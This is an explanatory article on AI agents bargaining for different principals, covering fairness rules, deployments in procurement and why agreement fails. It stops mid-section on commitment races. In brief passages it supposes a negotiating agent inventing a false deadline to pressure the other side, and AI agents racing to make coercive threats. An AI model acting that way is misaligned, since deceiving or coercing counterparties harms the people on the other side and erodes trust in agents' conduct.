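# AI systems that bargain for different people: fairness, transparency and failure to agree

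## What is the problem of machines bargaining for different people?

Companies have begun to use AI systems to negotiate with suppliers and customers. These systems propose terms, answer counteroffers and, at some firms, close the contract. If both sides use one, two systems bargain for people whose interests partly conflict, and those people may see only the result. The systems can fail to reach a deal that both sides would have welcomed, or agree to one that divides the gains in a way one side thinks is unfair.

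A pump manufacturer might need a batch of castings that a foundry can make. The manufacturer's purchasing system and the foundry's sales system would exchange offers on price and delivery date without human involvement. The companies are the *principals*, the people or organisations that a system negotiates for, and the systems are their *agents*.

The castings are worth $120,000 to the manufacturer if they arrive in six weeks and $132,000 if they arrive in three. Making them costs the foundry $70,000, or $74,000 with the overtime that a three-week delivery takes. Both companies have somewhere else to go. Another supplier would deliver in six weeks for $100,000, which would leave the manufacturer $20,000 ahead, and the foundry could use its furnaces for a different job at a profit of $10,000. Some of the possible outcomes, in thousands of dollars of profit, look like this:

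| Outcome | Manufacturer | Foundry |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 20 | 10 |
| Six weeks, $90,000 | 30 | 20 |
| Three weeks, $88,000 | 44 | 14 |
| Three weeks, $98,000 | 34 | 24 |
| Three weeks, $108,000 | 24 | 34 |

Each figure is a *utility*, a number that measures how good an outcome is for one party. Here the utility is profit, but it can cover anything a principal cares about. The utilities of different parties generally have no common unit, because multiplying all of one party's numbers by ten would not change that party's choices.

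The "no contract" row is the *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. It determines which deals would leave each party better off. For a three-week delivery, the manufacturer gains at any price below $112,000 and the foundry at any price above $84,000. If the foundry's other job fell through, it would gain at any price above $74,000, so its bargaining position would be weaker even though the castings were the same.

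The six-week contract at $90,000 is better for both companies than no contract, but the three-week contract at $98,000 gives each of them another $4,000. The three-week contracts make up the *Pareto frontier*, the set of outcomes that nobody can improve for one party without making another worse off. The companies would still disagree about which three-week contract to sign, since the manufacturer would like to pay $88,000 and the foundry would like to receive $108,000. This is a *bargaining problem*, a situation in which several agreements would benefit everyone but the parties rank them differently.

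Now suppose the manufacturer sets its agent to refuse any price above $95,000, and the foundry sets its agent to refuse any price below $105,000. Each limit seems reasonable to the company that set it and would leave the other side a profit, but together they rule out every deal. The companies fall back on 20 and 10 and lose $28,000 of possible gain. This is a *bargaining failure*, an outcome worse for every party than some agreement they could have reached. The six-week contract is also a bargaining failure by this definition, although both companies might be quite pleased with it. Such failures are easy to overlook because nobody sees the better contract the agents never discussed.

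### Neither pure coordination nor pure conflict

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, define a bargaining problem more formally as a game with several equilibria on the Pareto frontier, among which the principals have conflicting preferences. An equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

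If the principals have identical interests over those equilibria, the game is one of pure coordination. For example, the foundry's system and the manufacturer's might need to use the same file format for an order, when neither company minds which format it is. The systems can still fail to agree on one, say because a message is lost.

A small change to the payoffs turns this into a bargaining problem. In the game that Stastny and colleagues call Bach or Stravinsky, two players want to attend a concert together but have different tastes. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 3 and the second gets 2. If both choose Stravinsky, the payoffs swap, and if they choose differently, both get nothing. Both players want to agree, but that doesn't settle which concert to choose.

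The other extreme is pure conflict, such as chess, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Bargaining cannot fail there, because no outcome is better for both players than another. The castings contract mixes common interest and conflict, since both companies benefit from faster delivery but have opposed interests in the price. In practice, the two issues also affect each other. A foundry that could easily deliver in three weeks may hide this, hoping to sell the early date for a higher price, and the agents may then settle on six weeks.

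Bargaining also differs from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Stastny and colleagues point out that research on learning agents had mostly used games of this type, where "cooperation" has one obvious meaning. In a bargaining problem, several different outcomes could reasonably be called cooperation.

### An agent for each side, or one system for everyone

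In the castings case, each principal has its own agent. The companies could instead give their requirements to one system that proposes a contract for both, much as an office assistant program might set a meeting time for a whole team. The two arrangements raise different difficulties, though people often discuss them together.

When each side has its own agent, the problems come from how the agents deal with each other. Each has a reason to hide its principal's limits, since the manufacturer would offer much less if it learned that the foundry would accept $85,000. Each may bluff, or commit to a hard demand in the hope that the other gives way. One agent may be better at negotiating. The agents may also have been built around different ideas of a reasonable deal, by developers who have never spoken to each other.

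A single system acting for both companies has no rival to bluff, and if it knows their true costs it can choose the three-week delivery immediately. But the companies' interests still conflict over price, so someone must decide how much weight the system gives to each one's gain. The companies also have a reason to mislead the system, for instance by exaggerating their costs. And they have to trust its operator with their secrets and with the outcome. A manufacturer would have good reason to hesitate if the foundry's software supplier ran the system. Whether a shared mediator does better on balance depends on its rules and on who can enforce them.

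In both arrangements, a system can also fail the people it serves. Two agents might cooperate and reach the best available deal according to the scores their developers gave them, but still disappoint both companies because the scores left out something important.

### What is new when software does the bargaining

People have long bargained through lawyers, brokers and diplomats, and many of the problems above are as old as those professions. Software changes the situation in several ways.

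The most visible change is in speed and scale. NEC (2025), the Japanese technology company, described a trial from November 2024 in which its negotiating agent adjusted delivery dates and quantities with suppliers for about 1,300 parts. The agent reached agreement without help from purchasing staff in 95% of cases, and a negotiation took about 80 seconds instead of hours or days. These are NEC's figures for its own product, and NEC did not state in the announcement whether the suppliers also used AI. Still, nobody is going to follow every 80-second negotiation as it happens. An agent with a bad price limit repeats the mistake with every supplier, while a human buyer who picks the same limit may lose the company only one contract.

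Running many negotiations at once can also make the disagreement point unstable. MIT IDE's *How MIT Students Taught AI Agents to Trade* describes a student-designed system in which buyer and seller agents negotiate in many parallel "rooms". When two agents reach a deal, a supervising program compares it with what the other rooms are likely to produce and may hold it back, before passing a deal to a human supervisor. What an agent loses by walking away therefore depends on how talks in the other rooms are going at that moment.

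The foundry and the manufacturer could easily rent copies of the same model, since only a few companies make the strongest ones. This might help them agree, because two copies may arrive at the same compromise with little discussion. But a company that finds a weakness in its own agent might then exploit the same weakness in the other side's.

Software can also be inspected. A human negotiator cannot prove that she will walk away from any offer below $95,000, but a company could in principle make such a promise checkable by showing the other side its agent's code or instructions. This is much easier with a short program than with a large neural network, because nobody can reliably predict a network's behaviour from its internal numbers.

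The timing of training also matters. Stastny and colleagues consider principals who train their systems offline before releasing them to interact with each other, such as two companies that train negotiators separately and do not coordinate before deployment. Human negotiators who discover that the other side has a different notion of fairness can rethink their own, but an agent whose training is over can adapt only as far as that training allows.

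Finally, instructions leave much unsaid. Suppose the manufacturer tells its agent to get the lowest price but forgets to mention that early delivery is worth $12,000. The agent turns down three weeks at $93,000 and accepts six weeks at $85,000. It has followed its instructions, but each company is $4,000 worse off than under the deal it refused. An experienced human buyer would probably have known about the waiting order, or asked. Spelling things out does not always help. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* gives the example of a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that typically costs $1,000. The agent got a discount but committed the buyer to paying $900.

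### Where companies use such agents, and with how much authority

The main commercial use so far is in buying from suppliers. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) sorts the systems by how much they may do alone. At the lowest level, the software drafts terms and flags risks, and people negotiate. At the middle level, it can accept pre-approved clauses or adjust a price within set limits, while people keep the critical decisions. At the highest level, it negotiates from start to finish within limits the company sets. Walmart, the paper's example of full autonomy, uses AI to negotiate replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin goods without human approval. At the shipping company Maersk, a human expert approved the final agreement.

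Procurement Magazine (2026) reported in July that Walmart still relies on agents from Pactum, an automated negotiation company, to negotiate payment terms and price discounts with suppliers. Later that month, PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) listed Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone as companies that run AI negotiators at scale and described the resulting terms as binding. Maersk may still require human approval, since a person could approve the terms before they become binding.

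Most of the available results come from companies with something to sell. *Agentic Procurement* (2026), an analysis by the investment firm Activant Capital, cites figures from Pactum. According to Pactum, its software reached agreement with 68% of the Walmart suppliers it approached and lengthened payment terms by an average of 35 days. The other 32% may include both bargaining failures and talks where no deal would have suited both sides, but the agreement rate alone doesn't show which were which. Longer payment terms also benefit Walmart at its suppliers' expense, because suppliers wait longer for their money, unless they got something in return.

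These deployments are not yet typical. *Most Procurement AI Investments Are Stalling* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 240 senior purchasing managers at large companies, which the research firm Foundry carried out in January and February 2026. Of these managers, 82% were open to having AI agents negotiate purchases for them, and 6% already did so. Zycus, which sells purchasing software, sponsored the survey, so the 82% may be too high. The sponsorship is less likely to explain the low 6% figure, since a vendor would have little reason to understate current use.

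Agents on both sides of a contract are rarer still, though the idea dates from at least 2019. That year the Industrial Internet Consortium, an industry group, announced a testbed that would give a negotiating agent to each company making or receiving an order (ManufacturingTomorrow, *The Industrial Internet Consortium Announces AI Testbed Negotiation Automation Platform*, 2019). NEC, whose researcher led that testbed, now offers a system for the same purpose. According to NEC's product page, *Negotiation AI*, the system can negotiate with another AI system even if the two companies have not shared data or agreed on rules for mutual concessions beforehand.

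But suppliers have been slow to get agents of their own. *Anthropic’s Project Deal* (Artificial Lawyer, April 2026) still treated negotiations between two companies' agents as a future development, and named the need for both sides to have an agent as a barrier. The article was prompted by Anthropic's experiment with agents that traded real goods for people. Activant Capital similarly concluded in September that the market lacks a seller's agent that answers a buyer's agent with a counteroffer. Its view should be treated with some caution, because the firm invests in this sector and calls the gap an opportunity. The castings case, with no person on either side, is therefore somewhat ahead of ordinary business practice.

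### Where the research comes from

Most of the tools for studying these problems are older than the agents. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, provides the concepts of equilibrium and disagreement point. Mechanism design starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules under which self-interested parties will produce it. Computer scientists brought both into research on automated auctions and negotiation in the 1990s and early 2000s, and in 1997 Sarit Kraus urged the field to study agents with partly conflicting goals as well as teams with a common one. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) drew on this work in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* to propose a research programme. They defined cooperative AI as AI research that tries to help individuals, "humans and machines", find ways to improve their joint welfare, and they organised it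 around four abilities: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and building institutions such as norms and legal systems. They also warned that some of these abilities make it easier to coerce or exclude others. The aim of improving joint welfare is enough to reject the six-week castings contract, which leaves both companies worse off than they need be, but it does not settle whether the manufacturer should pay $88,000 or $108,000 for the faster one.

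## What counts as a fair bargain?

In the castings case, the obvious fair bargain is a three-week delivery at $98,000, which splits the $28,000 gain equally between the companies. Three of the four best-known rules for dividing gains lead to this price, and the fourth allows any price for a three-week delivery. The rules agree because the companies can shift profit from one to the other, dollar for dollar, by changing the price. Where the parties can't do that, the rules lead to different deals.

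Suppose a university and a museum share a telescope, and each has an agent that negotiates the observing schedule. The grant that paid for the telescope forbids them from paying each other for observing time. The university scores a schedule by the research it allows, and the museum by the hours that visitors spend at the eyepiece.

| Schedule | University | Museum |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement, telescope idle | 0 | 0 |
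| Public evenings only | 0 | 10 |
| Shared nights | 10 | 8 |
| Research only | 20 | 0 |

The parties can also mix schedules. If they toss a coin each week between shared nights and research only, the university's expected utility is 15 and the museum's is 4. By mixing, they can reach any point on the straight line between two outcomes, so the Pareto frontier runs from (0, 10) to (10, 8) and from there to (20, 0). With x for the university's utility and y for the museum's, the frontier is y = 10 − 0.2x up to (10, 8) and y = 16 − 0.8x after that.

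*Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) defines a bargaining problem in general terms as a set of utility pairs, one for each possible agreement, together with a disagreement point (x₀, y₀). The set must be convex, meaning it contains the whole line between any two of its points. It must also be closed and bounded, so that nobody can gain without limit, and it must include at least one agreement that both parties prefer to disagreement. Either party can bring about disagreement alone, because an agreement needs the consent of both. A *solution* is a rule that picks one point from the set in every such problem. It becomes a fairness norm when people adopt it as their standard of a fair deal.

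### Four solutions to one problem

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) proposed the best-known solution, which is to maximize the product of the two gains, (x − x₀)(y − y₀). Disagreement gives (0, 0) here, so the product is xy. Between (0, 10) and (10, 8) it equals x(10 − 0.2x), which rises until x = 10. After that it equals x(16 − 0.8x), which falls. The Nash solution is therefore shared nights, (10, 8), with a product of 80.

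Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, from *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975), gives both parties the same fraction of their best possible gain. Let x₁ and y₁ be the most that each could get from any deal the other would accept. The rule picks the highest point where (x − x₀)/(x₁ − x₀) = (y − y₀)/(y₁ − y₀). The university could get at most 20 and the museum at most 10, so y = x/2. That line meets the frontier where x/2 = 16 − 0.8x, at about (12.3, 6.2), and each party gets about 62% of its best possible gain. The parties could reach this point with shared nights in 77% of the weeks and research only in the rest.

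The egalitarian solution gives both parties the same gain, x − x₀ = y − y₀, and makes that gain as large as possible. Setting x = 10 − 0.2x gives about (8.3, 8.3).

The utilitarian solution maximises the sum x + y. The sum is 10 for public evenings, 18 for shared nights and 20 for research only, so the solution picks research only, which gives the university everything it wants and the museum nothing. The formula doesn't include the disagreement point, so without an extra condition the solution can leave someone worse off than no deal would. Still, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi provides the basis for a serious case for adding up utilities when one system serves several people.

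### The axioms behind the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions

The formulas look rather arbitrary on their own. Why multiply the gains? Nash's answer was to list properties, or axioms, that any reasonable solution should have, and to prove that only one formula has them all:

- Pareto optimality: the rule always picks a point on the Pareto frontier.
- Symmetry: if the parties' situations are identical, they get the same.
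- Scale invariance: multiplying one party's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change which deal the rule picks.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some agreements become unavailable, but the one that the rule picked is still there, the rule picks it again.

The telescope example shows how the proof works. Scale invariance lets us divide the university's utilities by 10 and the museum's by 8. Shared nights then becomes (1, 1), and no available outcome has a sum above 2. We can therefore enlarge the set to the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The triangle is symmetric, so symmetry and Pareto optimality leave only (1, 1). Shrinking it back to the real set removes other points but keeps (1, 1), so by the last axiom the answer is still (1, 1), which is shared nights.

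Kalai and Smorodinsky objected to that last axiom. Suppose a new schedule, worth 16 to the university and 6 to the museum, is added to the existing options. The best possible payoffs are still 20 for the university and 10 for the museum. But the Nash solution moves to the new schedule, because 16 × 6 = 96 is more than 80, and the museum drops from 8 to 6. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence with *individual monotonicity*, which requires that a party not lose when the set of agreements grows and the other party's best possible payoff stays the same. Only their solution satisfies this axiom together with Nash's other three. When the new schedule is added, it moves from (12.3, 6.2) to (13.6, 6.8), so both parties gain.

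But it violates the axiom they dropped. If a new regulation limits the university to a utility of 15, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves from (12.3, 6.2) to (10.9, 7.3), even though the first outcome is still possible. The university has lost only deals that it wasn't going to get, and it is a matter of opinion whether it should end up with less as a result. Nash thought that two people who would agree on an outcome anyway should be willing to rule out the others in advance. On the other hand, the university could fairly complain about how far it has come down from its maximum of 20, and that complaint is weaker if it could never have had more than 15.

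| Solution | Pareto optimal | Scale invariant | Independent of irrelevant alternatives | Monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | yes | yes | no | individually |
| Egalitarian | weakly | no | yes | strongly |
| Utilitarian | yes | no | yes | no |

A solution is *strongly* monotonic if nobody ever loses when the set of possible agreements grows. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is not, since lifting the university's limit of 15 takes the museum from 7.3 back down to 6.2. The egalitarian solution stays at (8.3, 8.3) with or without the limit, but equality can be wasteful. If the university could get no more than 5 from any deal, the egalitarian solution would be (5, 5), even though (5, 9) would be better for the museum and no worse for the university.

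### Comparing one party's gains with another's

The third column of the table matters most for software that acts on estimated preferences. Suppose the museum starts counting visitors' time in half-hours, which doubles all its scores without changing what it wants. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give the same schedules as before. In the old units, the egalitarian solution moves to (12.3, 6.2), which is worse for the museum, and the utilitarian solution moves to (10, 8), which is better for it. Kıbrıs points out that equalising gains treats the parties' payoffs as comparable. Adding up the payoffs makes the same assumption.

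An agent that has only inferred its principal's preferences has no good way to compare the principal's gains with another party's. It can learn from the museum's choices that the museum prefers shared nights to research only. It can also learn from the museum's choices between gambles how strong that preference is, relative to the museum's other options. But none of these choices depend on the unit used to measure the museum's utility, so more data about the museum don't help the agent compare the museum's gains with the university's.

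A developer could adopt a convention, such as scoring each principal's disagreement payoff as 0 and best outcome as 1. Equal gains on that scale are the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The convention is easy to apply, but it gives the same weight to a principal with a mild preference as to one whose livelihood depends on the deal. The developer could ask the principals how much they care, but both have a reason to exaggerate.

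The two scale-invariant solutions avoid the comparison, but each agent must still know how its own principal feels about risk. Kıbrıs uses the example of a country that wants to join the European Union and negotiates over the tariff t, between 0 and 1, that it may keep on European goods. If the Union's utility is 1 − t and the country's is t, the Nash solution is a tariff of one half. If the country dislikes risk and its utility is the square root of t, the tariff falls to one third. An agent that reports this much caution gives away a third of its principal's share, whether or not the report is accurate. In this example, each side does best to act as if it didn't mind risk at all.

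### Bargaining by alternating offers

Nash's axioms don't describe how the parties bargain. The economist Ariel Rubinstein modeled that process in 1982, and *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) explains his model in detail. Two players want to divide a dollar. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or refuses and makes a counteroffer in the next round, with no limit on the number of rounds. A dollar received one round later is worth only d dollars now, where d is between 0 and 1.

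Let s be the share a proposer can secure. A player who refuses an offer becomes the proposer one round later and can then get s, which is worth ds today. The current proposer must therefore offer at least ds, and has no reason to offer more. That leaves the proposer 1 − ds, which must equal s, so s = 1/(1 + d) and the other player gets d/(1 + d). If d is 0.9, the proposer gets about 53 cents and the other player 47. Rubinstein proved that if neither player believes threats that the other would be worse off carrying out, this is the only possible outcome, and the players agree in the first round.

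The advantage of going first shrinks as the rounds get shorter, because d approaches 1 and the split approaches half and half. Differences in patience still affect the split when rounds are short. With separate discount factors, the first proposer gets (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂), where d₁ is the proposer's own factor. If d₁ is 0.9 and d₂ is 0.8, the proposer gets 71 cents. If each round instead costs each player a fixed amount, the split is even more lopsided, and a first proposer whose rounds cost slightly less than the other player's gets the whole dollar.

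Binmore and colleagues note that if the players can split the dollar only into whole cents and d is above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium. They thought this case unusual, but it could apply to software agents that exchange an offer every second, because they lose almost nothing by waiting one more round. At 5% interest a year, a second's delay on the $28,000 in the castings case costs far less than a cent. Unless something else makes delay expensive, the model probably doesn't predict a single price for such agents.

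Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, studied one version in which the players are impatient and another in which talks may break down after any refusal. In both, the outcome approaches the Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes very small. In the telescope example, with a 10% risk of breakdown after each refusal, the result is about (11.0, 7.2) if the university proposes first and (9.9, 8.0) if the museum does. At a 1% risk, the results are (10.1, 7.9) and (10.0, 8.0), both almost the same as shared nights.

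Two equally placed and well-informed bargainers would end up near the maximum of the product of their gains anyway, so maximizing that product is a fairly stable norm for agents to adopt. That stability doesn't make the norm just, and the survey by Binmore and colleagues explicitly leaves aside what a just agreement would be.

### Should a strong starting position count?

So far the university and the museum have both started from zero. Now suppose the university can use its own older telescope until the parties agree, and that this is worth 6 to it. The product of gains becomes (x − 6)(16 − 0.8x), which is largest at x = 13, so the Nash solution moves to (13, 5.6). The museum is worse off, although the shared telescope has not changed.

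| Solution | Both start from 0 | University starts from 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | (10, 8) | (13, 5.6) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (12.3, 6.2) | (13.8, 4.9) |
| Egalitarian | (8.3, 8.3) | (12.2, 6.2) |
| Utilitarian | (20, 0) | (20, 0) |

The older telescope has this effect because the university benefits from it while the talks continue. Suppose the university could instead leave the talks for good and join another observatory, also worth 6. In the alternating-offers model, the outcome would remain (10, 8), because a threat to leave for 6 isn't credible when staying brings 10. An outside offer matters only if it beats what the party would get by staying. If the other observatory were worth 12, the university would get 12 and the museum 6.4. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) criticised economists for treating outside offers as disagreement payoffs, and in the experiment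 it reports, the alternating-offers prediction did well against the conventional one.

In the castings case, this distinction changes the price by $5,000. If both companies mainly fear that the talks will collapse, their alternatives, worth $20,000 and $10,000, are the disagreement point and the Nash price is $98,000. If the pressure to agree comes from delay, and the companies are equally patient and earn nothing while they talk, neither alternative is good enough to affect the price. They split the whole $58,000 of profit equally, at a price of $103,000. A designer who simply enters "what we get if there is no deal" into an agent may not notice that they have chosen between these two cases.

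A party can also worsen the other side's starting position. Suppose the university threatens to withdraw the staff who help at the museum's other events, which would leave the museum 4 worse off and the university 1 worse off. If the museum believes this, the disagreement point becomes (−1, −4) and the Nash solution becomes (12, 6.4). The university gains 2 without carrying out the threat. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended his theory to such cases by letting both sides choose their threats before they bargain. The result holds only if the threats are binding, because a party would otherwise have reason not to carry out a threat that hurts itself.

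The philosopher John Rawls argued that a fair rule should not honour advantages like these, at least when people choose the principles for their society's basic institutions. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) quotes a passage from *Justice as Fairness* in which Rawls denied that "To persons according to their threat advantage" could be a basis of political justice. He also objected to advantages from wealth, political power and native endowments, and measured mutual benefit from an equal division instead of from people's actual holdings.

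In a single contract, however, the parties can walk away. If the university's older telescope were worth 9 and a rule ignored it and picked (8.3, 8.3), the university would be better off without a deal and would refuse. A workable rule must therefore give each party at least what it can get alone. But this lower limit doesn't imply that the university should also get a larger share of the gains above it, as it does under the Nash solution.

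Threats seem harder to defend than wealth. The older telescope would be there even if the museum had never existed, but the threat to withdraw staff has value only because it would hurt the museum. Philosophers have applied bargaining theory to such questions since Richard Braithwaite used Nash's problem to study fair division in a 1954 lecture, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021). In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier excluded from the parties' starting positions whatever they had gained by coercion. A developer could try to build the same exclusion into an agent, but "our staff will work elsewhere if we can't agree" may be a threat or a plan, and the other side's agent can't tell which from the words alone. The exclusion also doesn't address Rawls's wider worry, because a rich party can have a strong position without threatening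 anyone.

### Fair outcomes and fair procedures

All four solutions use only the available utilities and the disagreement point, so two negotiations with the same numbers get the same answer, however different they are otherwise. Kıbrıs reports that critics have attacked the theory for this. Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah (2023), in *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems*, describe three principles of outcome fairness that people apply in negotiations. *Equity* makes the outcome proportional to what each party put in, *equality* makes the outcomes comparable, and *need* gives more to the party that needs more. Equity would favour the university if it had paid three quarters of the telescope's running costs, and need would favour the museum if it would have to close without its public evenings. The utilities don't include the running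 costs, and they include the risk of closure only as part of a number that can't be compared with the university's.

Jonker and colleagues distinguish procedural fairness from the fairness of the outcome, and a bargain can easily have one without the other. The university and the museum could use a single coin toss to choose between research only and public evenings only. Neither could object to the procedure, and Nash himself allowed that a "fair bargain" might use chance to decide who gains. But before the toss the university can expect 10 and the museum 5, while shared nights would give the university the same 10 and the museum 8. The university's agent might instead reach (10, 8) by inventing a deadline, in which case the division would be reasonable but the museum would still have good reason to feel cheated.

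A procedure with the same rules for everyone can still favour one side. If waiting a round halves the value of a deal, the first proposer in Rubinstein's model gets two thirds. Tossing a coin for the first move gives both players the same chances, but one still ends up with twice as much as the other.

A designer can sometimes start from the desired outcome and work backwards to a procedure that produces it. Binmore and colleagues describe a game by the economist Hervé Moulin that leads to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The two players bid for the right to propose first, and each bid is a probability p. If the loser rejects the winner's proposal, the loser may make a counterproposal, which a lottery puts into effect with probability p. Otherwise there is no deal. If the university wins, the museum can reject its proposal and demand public evenings only, which is worth 10p on average, so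 the university has to offer at least that. The higher the winning bid, the more the winner must offer, and bidding stops at about 62%, where the museum gets 6.2 and the university 12.3. Binmore and colleagues doubted whether such an auction counts as bargaining in the ordinary sense, but that may matter less for software, which can follow an unfamiliar protocol as easily as a familiar one.

Jonker and colleagues propose that software supporting a human negotiator should let that person decide which principle of fairness counts. The software can calculate several measures of fairness and point out when a deal scores badly on one of them. This is practical when a person takes part in a single negotiation, but a company whose agent settles hundreds of deals unsupervised would have to choose the principle beforehand, probably without knowing which one its suppliers' agents use.

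## Why do bargainers fail to agree when both would gain?

Some negotiations fail because an agent makes a mistake. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a study of bargaining between language models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 tried 13 times to accept an offer that would have left it with a loss, although it had access to its own value or cost. None of these attempts happened when the agents had full information. More capable agents will probably make fewer such mistakes. But some causes of failure would remain even if both agents reasoned perfectly and served their principals loyally. Each side may have information that would weaken its position if revealed. The sides may also be unable to commit to a deal, or may commit to a demand too quickly.

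### Private information

Suppose the manufacturer wants to buy a used press from the foundry. The manufacturer's agent knows what the press is worth to the manufacturer, and the foundry's agent knows the lowest price the foundry could accept, which we can call the foundry's cost. Neither agent can prove its figure to the other. Both companies can gain whenever the value is higher than the cost, but even then the agents may fail to agree on a price.

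Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that they can't. Their theorem is about one seller, one buyer and a single indivisible object. Each side knows its own valuation and sees the other's as a random draw from a known range. The two draws are independent, every value within each range is possible, and the ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure beforehand that a deal is worthwhile. Both sides are neutral about risk, and an extra dollar is always worth the same to them. Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure can have all four of the following properties:

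- Honesty: each side does best by reporting its true valuation if the other side does so too.
- Voluntary participation: each side, knowing its own valuation, expects to lose nothing by taking part.
- No subsidy: no outsider puts in money.
- Efficiency: the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and only then.

A proof about procedures that meet the honesty condition also covers all the others, including ordinary haggling, in which both sides bluff. If two agents bluff in the way that serves each of them best, we could replace the haggling with a program that asks for their true valuations and then does the same bluffing for them. Neither agent would have a reason to lie to the program, so it would be an honest procedure with the same outcome as the haggling.

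A simple case shows why the gains from trade fall short. Prices are in units of $100,000, and the manufacturer's value v and the foundry's cost c are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In an efficient procedure, a buyer with value v gets the press with probability v, because that is the chance that the cost is lower. That buyer could claim a slightly lower value and, whenever the claim won the press, would gain more than a buyer who really had that value. To make honesty worthwhile, the buyer's expected gain must therefore rise with v at a rate equal to the chance of getting the press. The gain must then be at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. The seller needs another 1/6 for the same reason. Together they need 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6 on average, since half of all pairs have something to gain and the average gap between value and cost in those pairs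 is 1/3. An outsider would have to supply the missing 1/6.

Without a subsidy, some worthwhile deals must fail. The economists Chatterjee and Samuelson studied a simple procedure called the split-the-difference auction. Both sides name a price at the same time, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In one equilibrium, a seller with cost c asks 2c/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value v bids 2v/3 + 1/12.

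If the buyer raises the bid b slightly, they make deals with a few more sellers, each worth v − b to the buyer. But this also raises the price by half the increase in every deal the buyer would have made anyway, with sellers who ask between 1/4 and b. The best bid balances these two effects, so v − b = (b − 1/4)/2, which gives b = 2v/3 + 1/12. The seller's ask follows in the same way.

If the press is worth $60,000 to the manufacturer and $40,000 to the foundry, the manufacturer bids about $48,300 and the foundry asks about $51,700. The bid is below the ask, so they don't trade, and they miss a gain of $20,000. They trade only if the press is worth at least $25,000 more to the manufacturer than to the foundry. This happens with probability 9/32, and the average gain in those deals is $50,000, so the expected gain is about $14,100. That is 84% of the possible $16,700, and Myerson and Satterthwaite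 showed that no other procedure does better on average in this case. Of the deals that would benefit both sides, 7 in 16 fail, but these are the ones with the least to gain. They are worth about $12,000 each on average, compared with $50,000 for the deals that go through.

More intelligence wouldn't help the agents agree, since the theorem already assumes that both choose their best strategies. More loyalty might even make agreement less likely. *Loyal Agents* (2026) reports on training language models to protect their principals' information. Most of the trained agent's replies leaked nothing, and the remaining leaks were concentrated in bargaining, where a price ceiling or a deadline comes up naturally. Such a leak can make a deal possible, though usually on worse terms for the side that leaked. As training removes the leaks, real agents come closer to the situation in which the theorem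 applies.

The theorem holds only under certain conditions. If everyone knows that the press is worth at least $60,000 to the manufacturer and at most $50,000 to the foundry, both will always accept a fixed price of $55,000. Myerson and Satterthwaite also give an example in which the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile deal, but this stops working if the values in between become even slightly possible. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that efficient trade is possible if the parties are sufficiently averse to risk, or if the value of money to them changes enough with their wealth. This exception probably matters less for a large company's routine purchases, because no single deal puts much at risk. The agents' best option may be to prove their valuations to each other, if some technology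 lets them.

### Binding yourself before the other side does

Now suppose both agents know all the figures in the castings case. They could agree on a three-week delivery at $98,000, which would leave each company $14,000 better off than with no contract. But each agent can also make a *commitment*, which binds it in advance to a course of action. The manufacturer's agent can commit to paying at most $91,000, and the foundry's agent can commit to accepting no less than $105,000. The table shows each company's gain over no contract in thousands of dollars, with the manufacturer's first.

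| | Foundry flexible | Foundry insists on $105,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer flexible | 14, 14 | 7, 21 |
| Manufacturer insists on $91,000 | 21, 7 | 0, 0 |

If the manufacturer's agent commits first and the foundry's agent sees it, the foundry does best to accept $91,000, because a gain of $7,000 is better than nothing. Each side would therefore like to commit before the other. If both commit at the same moment, or without knowing what the other has done, they get nothing. In one equilibrium, each side commits half the time. They miss the deal in a quarter of cases and average $10,500 each, less than the $14,000 each would get if both stayed flexible.

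This game has the structure of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, unless the other driver has just done the same. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that advanced AI systems could end up racing to commit first, with disastrous results.

An agent that chooses only by expected consequences, regardless of how a situation came about, gives in to a credible threat because giving in has better consequences from then on. It also threatens others whenever they are likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control the others, so each has a reason to commit early, before it has thought carefully about what to commit to. Committing first here means that the other agent learns of the commitment while it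 is still free to choose, whatever the order in time.

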